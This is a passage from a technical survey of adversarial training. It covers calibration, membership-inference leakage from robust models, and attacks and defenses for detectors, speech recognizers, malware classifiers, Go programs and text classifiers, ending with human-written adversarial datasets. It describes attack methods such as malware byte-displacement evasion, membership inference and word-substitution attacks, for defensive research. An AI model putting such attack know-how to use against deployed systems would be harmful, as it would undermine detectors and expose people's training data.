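*Soften to Defend* (2024) found that adversarial training reduced the overconfidence that ordinary networks tend to show and improved calibration on clean images, but that calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly as training continued. Robust overfitting would produce this rise, because the network grows more confident on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images falls.

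Some robust networks are underconfident on clean images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust CIFAR-10 networks have 60% to 70% confidence on images they classify correctly, while many ordinary networks have 95% or more. The robust models in *VanillaBench* average about 87% clean accuracy, so confidence this low understates how often they are right.

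A common correction for poor calibration is temperature rescaling, which divides all class scores by one constant. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar damage. Adversarially trained networks were already better calibrated than ordinary ones, and rescaling reduced their calibration error from 10.8% to 6.7% after ℓ∞ training and from 10.5% to 5.8% after ℓ2 training. But one constant can't correct a network that is underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on attacked ones, because raising its confidence on clean inputs also raises it on attacked ones.

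An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) demonstrates such attacks, which do not affect robust accuracy. They matter when, for example, a system passes uncertain cases to a person. The paper also reports that training on such attacks improves calibration guarantees.

### What a robust model reveals about its training data

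In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If the training set consists of a hospital's patient records, confirming that a person's record was in it reveals that they were treated there. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the model's confidence on it exceeds a threshold.

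Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested attacks that guess whether an example was in a CIFAR-10 network's training set. Random guessing is right half the time. The attack was right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.67% for a PGD-trained one. Its accuracy also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.54% at 2/255 to 72.43% at 4/255.

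The PGD-trained network had 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. An outsider can therefore attack an image and check whether the model's confidence stays high, which suggests that the image was in the training set. Adversarial training is meant to keep predictions constant in a region around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the decision boundary. Song and colleagues confirmed this by removing a few images and retraining. Predictions on the removed images changed more for the robust network than for the ordinary one.

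This influence is closely related to memorization. An example's memorization score is the chance that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance that it does so after training without it. If the chances are 95% and 30%, the score is 0.65. Scores tend to be high for unusual images, which a network can't learn to label from other examples.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, objected that threshold attacks miss these images because networks are less confident about them. On CIFAR-100, a threshold attack was right 75.62% of the time overall but found 0.08% of members when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of non-members. They repeated the comparison with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which found 25.71% under the same limit. LiRA trains many networks, half with a given image and half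 without, and checks which group's confidence on that image is closer to the target network's.

The table shows the share of members LiRA found at the 0.1% limit. Adversarial weight perturbation also perturbs the weights during training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.20% | 34.17% |
| PGD | 23.78% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 17.88% | 60.23% |
| PGD with adversarial weight perturbation | 10.58% | 39.92% |

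The newer attack therefore confirmed the leak. PGD training also raised the memorization scores of most images. But the last row suggests that much of the leak comes from overfitting, since weight perturbation revealed far less than plain PGD even though it usually improves robustness. The PGD networks fitted over 99% of their clean training images, and early stopping might also have reduced the leak. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also links memorization in adversarial training to robust overfitting.

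*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier tests often overstated the attack's power by using overconfident models and assuming that half of all candidates were members. If only 1% were members, then at the CIFAR-10 rates in the table, 71% of the images flagged for the PGD network would be true members, compared with 45% for the ordinary network. Training designed to avoid overfitting also weakened the attack significantly.

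Differential privacy protects training data by adding noise during training, which limits any single example's influence. Luo and Li (2024) found in *DeMem* that it also reduced the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 81.34% to below 39%. Their method instead penalizes variation in the loss across a batch, which limits how closely the network fits unusual examples. It reduced the share of training examples identified by membership inference from 20.29% to 12.39% and lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67.23% to 64.65%.

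Robust features may also make training images easier to reconstruct. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied attacks that rebuild a recognizable face from a face-recognition model. Among defenses meant to limit the information a model keeps, those that prevented more reconstructions were also more vulnerable to tiny perturbations. Torp and colleagues then reversed adversarial training by training models to predict the wrong label on adversarially perturbed images. The share of reconstructions that another network recognized fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, the defenses they compared had essentially no accuracy under attack at 8/255, so the comparison does not show how much a strongly robust model would reveal.

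### When adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore features weaker than ε, which usually lowers clean accuracy but can also raise it. When ε is small, many of these features are chance patterns in a limited training set, so ignoring them reduces overfitting. A larger ε makes the model also ignore weak features that do predict the label, which lowers accuracy.

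Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and others introduced in 2015, uses this regularizing effect. It searches for the small perturbation that most changes the model's prediction and adds a penalty for that change to the usual training loss on clean images. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES and needs no labels, so it can also smooth predictions around unlabeled images. On MNIST, the method reduced test error from 1.11% to 0.64%.

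In 2019 Xie and others improved accuracy on ImageNet with AdvProp, even though they used perturbations of up to 4/255, the usual budget for robustness. They trained on both clean and attacked images, and attributed earlier losses of accuracy to batch normalization, because the two kinds of image produce different internal statistics. If a channel averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a shared average of 2 is wrong for both. AdvProp keeps separate normalization layers for each kind and shares all other weights. The finished network uses only the normalization layers for clean images, so it is tuned for ordinary images rather than for resisting attacks. The method raised the accuracy of a large EfficientNet by 0.7 points, and an even larger one reached 85.5%. Smaller networks did better with weaker attacks, which suggests that they had less capacity to fit both kinds of image.

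Two methods from 2019 applied adversarial training to fine-tuning text models, where a large pretrained network can easily overfit a small dataset. Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so both methods perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. FreeLB, by Zhu and others, takes several attack steps and combines the weight gradients from all of them into one update. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

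SMART, by Jiang and others, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when small changes to an input change the model's prediction, much like virtual adversarial training. It also limits how much each update can change the model's predictions, which helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. FreeLB and SMART perturb the model's internal representation of the text, so better scores do not show that the model would withstand an attacker who rewrites the words.

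### Transferring robust features

A robust network can also be a better starting point for another task. In 2020 Salman and others took ImageNet networks trained with different ℓ2 budgets and adapted them to twelve other image datasets, either by training only a new final layer or by fine-tuning the whole network. Robust networks often did better than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

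Adversarial training on ImageNet probably helps models transfer to other datasets because features that survive an attack tend to be more general, while faint patterns useful for ImageNet are less useful elsewhere. But higher ImageNet accuracy also helps transfer, and training with a larger perturbation budget lowers that accuracy. The best budget balances these two effects and differed between datasets.

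### Do robust models see as people do?

Several findings suggest that robust networks are closer to primate vision than ordinary networks are. There is evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, and robust networks are also better at producing images that control the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. In a 2020 study by Golan and others, people shown images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed tended to agree with the robust one.

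In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks also agree with people about what an image shows. They took four highly robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

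On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other participants matched a given person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average about 50%, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches a given person. None did clearly better than the others, although a network that shared people's category boundaries could have reached about 86%.

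Results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are better evidence of a general gap between robust networks and people. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks among them were not noticeably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their result is compatible with the earlier evidence that ordinary networks are further from people than robust ones.

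Adversarial training does not directly constrain where class boundaries lie beyond the perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues explored this region by adjusting random noise until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 10 to 20.

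Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy assigned a narrower range of images to each class, but even the most robust had far wider ranges than the photographs covered. Only the few classes with the narrowest ranges produced images that looked to people like the right object. The measured gap between networks and people is probably too large, because people also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures, which the photographs don't cover. That can't explain why a network confidently labels apparent noise as a cat.

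## Detection, speech, malware and game-playing agents

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, and an attacker can shift any pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. An object detector, by contrast, gives dozens of answers at once, a program may stop working if one byte changes, and a robot's mistake affects what happens to it afterward. Developers who apply adversarial training to these systems have to redefine the loss, the allowed changes or the attacker.

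### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Training minimizes a classification loss for the classes plus a localization loss for the boxes. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacking either loss also harms the other task, because both tasks share most of the network. But the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often in direction, so an attack on their sum can be a poor compromise.

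Their method makes two altered copies of each image, one with a gradient step that raises the classification loss and one with a step that raises the localization loss. It then trains on the copy with the higher total loss. The table shows results on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, at a budget of 8/255. The measure is mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

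| Attack used in training | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Classification loss | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Localization loss | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Sum of the losses | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Worse of the two | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Later methods refined the attack further. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each loss so that none dominates, and balances the classes in an image. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) adds a third loss, for whether a box contains any object.

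A stronger test removed most of the differences between attack losses. Earlier evaluations used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, but Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each. On Faster R-CNN, a common detector, Zhang and Wang's method scored 18.2% under an attack on classification, the class-balanced method 19.1% and plain training on the summed loss 19.0%. Another published defense, AARD, had a reported score of 41.5%, but in the stronger test on the older detector SSD it scored 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended network.

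The choice of pretrained backbone mattered far more. The backbone is the large network that extracts features from the image, and developers usually pretrain it on ImageNet with ordinary training. Li and colleagues instead used one pretrained on ImageNet with adversarial training. With plain training of the detector, this raised accuracy from 19.0% to 32.2% under attack and from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images, where an ordinary detector reaches 80.4%. They attribute the gain to data, saying that robustness takes many examples and PASCAL VOC has only 16,551 training images. The backbone also needed a tenth of the usual learning rate. At the full rate, robust accuracy was only 21.2%, so fine-tuning had apparently undone most of what the backbone had learned.

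On the larger MS-COCO dataset, three very different detector designs with the same backbone scored between 25.2% and 27.7% under the classification attack with a perturbation size of 4/255. A more robust backbone raised all three to about 32%, but small objects remained almost unprotected.

### Segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker has to change more than 100,000 decisions with one perturbation. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains that the usual attack does this badly because it adds up the cross-entropy of all pixels, and cross-entropy has its largest gradients where the model is already wrong. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.01 at one pixel and 0.9 at another. The gradients with respect to the correct class's score then have sizes 0.99 and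 0.1, so the first pixel, which is already misclassified, influences the next step about ten times as much as the second.

The segmentation attacks either leave misclassified pixels out of the loss or use a loss whose gradient fades as the correct class's probability approaches zero. The search starts with twice the allowed perturbation size and reduces it in stages, which helps it avoid getting stuck. A standard test combines three such attacks. On DDC-AT, an earlier adversarially trained model, two older attacks had left 7.1% and 3.9% of pixels correct at 2/255, and the new test left 0.2%. At 8/255, no pixels remained correct. The test includes no gradient-free attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

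A robust backbone helped here too. After 50 epochs of training with two attack steps, a model that started from an ordinary backbone had 2.6% pixel accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255, while one that started from a robust backbone had 86.7%. The model that started from an ordinary backbone needed 300 epochs to catch up. With five attack steps in training, the model that started from a robust backbone had 92.7% accuracy on clean PASCAL VOC images and 71.7% under perturbations of up to 8/255.

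Pixel accuracy overstates how well these models perform, since large regions such as the background account for many of the pixels. A stricter measure computes the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class and averages the results. The same model scored only 34.6% on this measure at 8/255. Croce and colleagues also tried their new attack losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. A loss that ignores misclassified pixels is useful for an attack, but in training it does little to correct those errors.

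### Speech

*Hear No Evil* (2022) describes the usual attack on a speech recognizer, which adds faint noise to make the system transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. A fixed limit on the change to each audio sample poorly reflects what people hear, because the same noise can be obvious in a pause and inaudible under a loud vowel. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner measured the noise in decibels relative to the recording. Noise 30 decibels quieter than the speech has about 3% of its amplitude. In 2019 Qin and others kept the noise quiet enough for louder sounds at nearby frequencies to hide it.

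There is little evidence that adversarial training protects speech recognizers. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues added FGSM examples to the training data and combined this with a teacher network. This reduced word errors by a relative 23% on a benchmark of noisy recordings. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) lists this result among defenses, but cautions that adversarial training may fail against unknown attacks. The 23% reduction concerns background noise and differences between recording channels, so it is more like AdvProp's gains in ordinary accuracy than a measurement of robustness to an attacker.

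*Hear No Evil* instead trains one shared network on several tasks, in the hope that features useful for all of them are harder to attack. It found that robustness depended on the choice of tasks, and that careless use of the extra outputs at prediction time could reduce it.

### Malware that must still run

Many malware detectors convert a program to a list of features, such as which system functions it calls, and classify the program from that list. An attacker could easily compute a change to the list that fools the detector, but there may be no working program with the changed features. Even when there is one, some changes are much easier to make than others. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that ready-made tools can add a section to a file, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code.

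This asymmetry also suggests a defense. If adding a feature can only raise a detector's suspicion score, an attacker who can only add features cannot lower it. The paper proves that every robust detector has this structure for some choice of features.

Early adversarial training worked on features. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues to lists of zeros and ones. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained a network that reads the bytes of Windows programs, using three attacks that keep the program working:

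- In-place replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones.
- Displacement moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect.
- The appending attack, by Kreuk and others, adds bytes at the end of the file.

Computation time was the main obstacle. One in-place attack averaged 4,424 seconds, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The group limited the attacks to between one and ten rounds, sped up the code and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel, which reduced a pass to between one and ten days.

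The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The detection rate is the share of unaltered malware caught when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. The second row gives averages over four networks.

| Training | Detection rate | Displacement | In-place | Appending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Displacement only | 94.8% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| All three attacks | 91.2% | 14% | 13% | 21% |

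Training on one attack alone lowered that attack's success rate to as little as 5% for displacement, 6% for in-place replacement and 30% for appending. Weak attacks were enough for training. The test attacks ran for up to 200 rounds, yet training on a single round of displacement lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 30%. Training on random displacements, chosen without regard to the detector, lowered it only to 78%.

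When Lucas and colleagues trained on files that the appending attack could enlarge by up to 5% instead of 1%, the detection rate fell to 17% and attacks succeeded more often. They measured attack success on only 100 malicious files, so differences of a few points mean little. The same group returned to the problem of long training times in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024).

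Malware papers from 2025 and 2026 agree that the choice of attack used in training matters, but they differ on how far the resulting protection extends. *RoMA* (2025), a method for attributing malware to its makers, reports higher accuracy on attacked and unaltered files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that training on correctly labeled adversarial files consistently lowered evasion rates, though many of the dataset's files fool only weak detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared training on PGD with training on MalGuise, an attack that alters the program itself. Training on MalGuise did not protect against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise.

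The most detailed of these studies, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which fragments of harmless apps to insert into Android malware. It then hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds, using either this attacker or APG, an older attack that greedily picks the most useful fragment. The new attacker still succeeded 62.4% of the time against detectors trained on APG. Against detectors trained on the new attacker, its success rate fell to 9.9% and APG's to 16.3%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the new attacker's attacks, since APG reuses the same few fragments.

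That protection depended on the attacker having no new material. In another test, the defender trained with half of the fragments. The new attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half and 91.3% with the full set.

Malware also changes over the years, so detectors need regular updates. Updating the hardened detectors on new samples alone raised a stored attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%, averaged over three years. Including adversarial samples in the updates kept the rate at 0.6%. But the attacker's strategy stayed fixed, whereas a real attacker would retrain against each update.

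### Agents that act over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error from rewards. An attack on observations changes what the agent perceives but not the environment itself, as when someone tampers with a robot's sensor readings. In an attack by an opponent, another agent in the same environment creates real situations that the policy handles badly.

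In 2017, Pinto and others introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a simulated robot against an adversary. The adversary is a second agent that pushes on the robot's body and receives the negative of the robot's reward, so the game is zero-sum. Training updates the robot's policy several times while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed. The resulting robots performed better with unfamiliar friction and body mass.

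In 2020, Zhang and others formalized attacks on observations as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the true observation s with some s′ from an allowed set around it. The agent acts on s′, but the environment responds according to s. Finding the best attack against a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem. The defender's problem is harder, because there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

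They proved that the attack can lower the policy's expected total reward by at most

2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D.

Here R is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed change to the observation can cause. The regularizer therefore penalizes the largest difference between the policy's outputs on true and altered observations, much like the second term of TRADES.

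The square in the bound arises because a longer task gives the attacker more chances to cause a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all later steps. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for 100 steps, and an attack causes a wrong action 1% of the time. If the robot loses only that step's point when it makes a mistake, its expected score is 99. If it falls at the first mistake and earns nothing more, its expected score is about 63.

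The bound guarantees little for long tasks. With R = 1 and D = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1.8 out of a maximum total reward of 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it allows a loss of 198, although the maximum is 100. Evidence that the regularizer helps on long tasks therefore has to come from experiments.

Those experiments depend on a well-tuned attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defenses against 432 versions of one learned attacker, each with different training settings. The most damaging 5% of versions for one defense overlapped little with those for another. Reusing one attacker's settings across defenses can therefore make a weak defense look strong, as reused attacks did for image classifiers.

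The zero-sum setup has also drawn criticism. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, argues that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, so that the robot overfits to a weak opponent. The paper instead gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures. In cooperative games, an adversary can win by refusing to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an unrestricted adversary collected no coins and every partner scored zero, which revealed nothing about the partners' weaknesses. The paper's method found weaknesses by restricting the adversary to rational behavior.

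### The Go experiments

In 2020 Gleave and others trained opponents that defeated simulated humanoid players through odd behavior, but those players were below human level. In 2023 Wang and others trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays at a superhuman level. Amateurs could beat the adversary. It trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. In its main attack, called the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

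Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who were already starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from cyclic positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused its vulnerability.

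Each defense then faced newly trained adversaries. Visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defense | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
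| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary won no games against the first defense. The gift attack that replaced it works differently. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a separately trained adversary won most games against it at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much training computation.

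The defenses still had some value. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. The ninth-round adversary did better at high search, but it built on all the earlier rounds and used 26% as much computation as the defender.

These failures are striking because Go avoids some of the usual obstacles to robustness. The rules limit every move, and in principle a program can become robust without losing ordinary strength. The new cyclic attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and people found them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the danger they have in common.

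Tseng and colleagues suspect that training needs many more kinds of attack. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The Android results support their suspicion, since the more varied attacker produced the more robust detectors. But even those detectors failed once the attacker had new code fragments, so variety within a fixed set of moves may not be enough. For Go, Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against populations of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack.

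## Text classifiers and attacks written by people

A text classifier assigns a label to a passage, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. PGD cannot attack it directly, because a small step away from a word's embedding, its numerical form inside the model, almost always lands on a point that matches no word an attacker could type. FreeLB trains on such points to raise accuracy on ordinary text. But a real attacker has to replace one word with another and keep the meaning, since otherwise the original label may no longer be right.

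The usual threat model lets the attacker replace each word with one from a list of near-synonyms. If the lists offer three substitutes for "clever" (smart, witty, ingenious) and two each for "film" (movie, picture), "moving" (touching, stirring) and "ending" (finale, conclusion), the review "A clever film with a moving ending" has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 versions, counting the original. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word in film reviews from IMDB, which gave the median review 10^31 versions.

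Giving all synonyms the same embedding would remove the problem, but synonyms form chains. Jia and colleagues found that linking every word to its neighbors, and those to theirs, would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Training against word substitutions

The most direct defense is to search for substitutions that cause misclassification and train on them. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) did this with paraphrased words and sentences. On a news dataset, one network's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 32.7% on attacked text and from 93.3% to 94.5% on unaltered text.

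Search is slow, however. Jia and colleagues tested with an attack that keeps 60 altered versions of a review and repeatedly changes and combines them. It took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, so attacking 25,000 reviews once would take more than three days. The researchers therefore ruled out running a search at every training step.

In another defense, the attacker mixes the embeddings of the allowed synonyms, for example 50% "film", 30% "movie" and 20% "picture". All such mixtures form the convex hull of the embeddings. The proportions can change by small amounts, so gradient ascent works again. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues for the hull because it is the smallest convex set that contains every allowed word, and a larger set would add perturbations that only make learning harder. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet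 Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) starts the search from random points in a somewhat enlarged hull. *Less is More* (2023) drops the gradient and shifts the mixture toward rarer words. A model that resisted every mixture would also resist every substitution, but the search can miss the worst mixture, just as PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

Jia and colleagues computed a limit on how much any combination of word substitutions can change a classifier's score. Suppose "film" can be replaced with "movie" or "picture", and the first two embedding values are (0.2, 0.1) for "film", (0.5, 0.3) for "movie" and (−0.1, 0.4) for "picture". The first value then lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. If a unit in the next layer computes twice the first value minus three times the second, its output is at most 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 and at least 2 × (−0.1) − 3 × 0.4 = −1.4. Repeating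 this through every layer gives a range for the final score. If the whole range falls on the correct side of the decision boundary, no combination of these substitutions can change the prediction.

The ranges contain every possible output but are wider than necessary. The three words give outputs of 0.1, 0.1 and −1.4, so the upper limit of 0.7 is higher than it needs to be. Training tightens the ranges by minimizing a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the ranges allow. An epoch takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training. The results below are for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

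| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last network's true robust accuracy on these reviews therefore lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Its clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for ordinary training. Overfitting does not explain this loss, because the network had only 86% clean accuracy on its training reviews. Random substitutions helped more on short texts, which have fewer possible versions. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, they raised a simple model's accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%, and interval bounds raised it to 75.0%.

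*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to single-character changes as well as synonyms. But the ranges widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to use on BERT, a deep pretrained language model. It reached 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB with a different method. More recent work on certificates includes *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026). The 2025 paper still defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbors in an embedding space.

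### Substitutions that change the meaning

Words that are close together in an embedding space often can't replace each other without changing the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers judged whether the substitutions made by several attacks preserved the meaning. For every attack, they tended to disagree that the meaning was preserved, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave attacked texts an average of 2.11 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed a much stricter standard, an average of at least 4 on a five-point scale.

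If a substitution turns a positive review into a lukewarm one, the model's changed answer may be correct. Counting that as an error understates robustness, and training on the altered review with its old label adds label noise. Certificates have the same weakness because they cover every substitution on the allowed list, including any that change the meaning. The eight-point drop in clean accuracy from interval training may come partly from forcing the network to ignore real differences between words.

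In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers changed words one after another while watching a classifier's response, and produced many successful attacks that kept the meaning. Their texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms but took far less computation to produce. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that people tend to replace the words that most affect the model's output, as many automated attacks do.

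### People in place of the inner attack

People can also write entirely new inputs. In human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection, they write inputs that fool the current model, and other people check the labels. Developers then retrain the model on the results and repeat the process.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of data collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. At least two people confirmed the label of every test example. The rounds produced 162,865 training examples. The table gives results for RoBERTa, a stronger successor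 to BERT, on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%.

| Round | Statements that fooled the model | RoBERTa, older data only | RoBERTa, new data added | New data added, passage hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 24.2% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 22.4% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The new data raised accuracy on all three test sets and did not lower it on ordinary benchmarks. But in rounds 2 and 3, a model did almost as well without the passage as with it, so much of the gain there may come from cues in how workers phrase their statements. The drop in the first column also overstates the effect of retraining, because workers were trying to fool BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in later rounds.

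*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdversarialQA, a dataset of 36,000 questions about short passages. Workers wrote each question to fool one of three models, with a third of the questions aimed at each. They fooled BiDAF, the weakest model, 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. Bartolo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind and scored it by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. SQuAD is a standard set of questions written without a model.

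| Training questions | Score on SQuAD | Score on questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written against a much weaker model helped almost as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa, and it reduced accuracy on SQuAD less. Mixing the adversarial questions with the full SQuAD training set eliminated that loss. Some of RoBERTa's failures also depended on the random seed used in training. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with a different seed, it correctly answered about 16% of the questions that the original model had gotten wrong.

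*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform where anyone could try to fool current models. It started with language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For sentiment, workers who edited a real review produced more varied sentences than those who wrote from scratch. For hate speech, the organizers trained analysts instead of hiring crowd workers, because hateful language depends heavily on context.

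### One round or twenty

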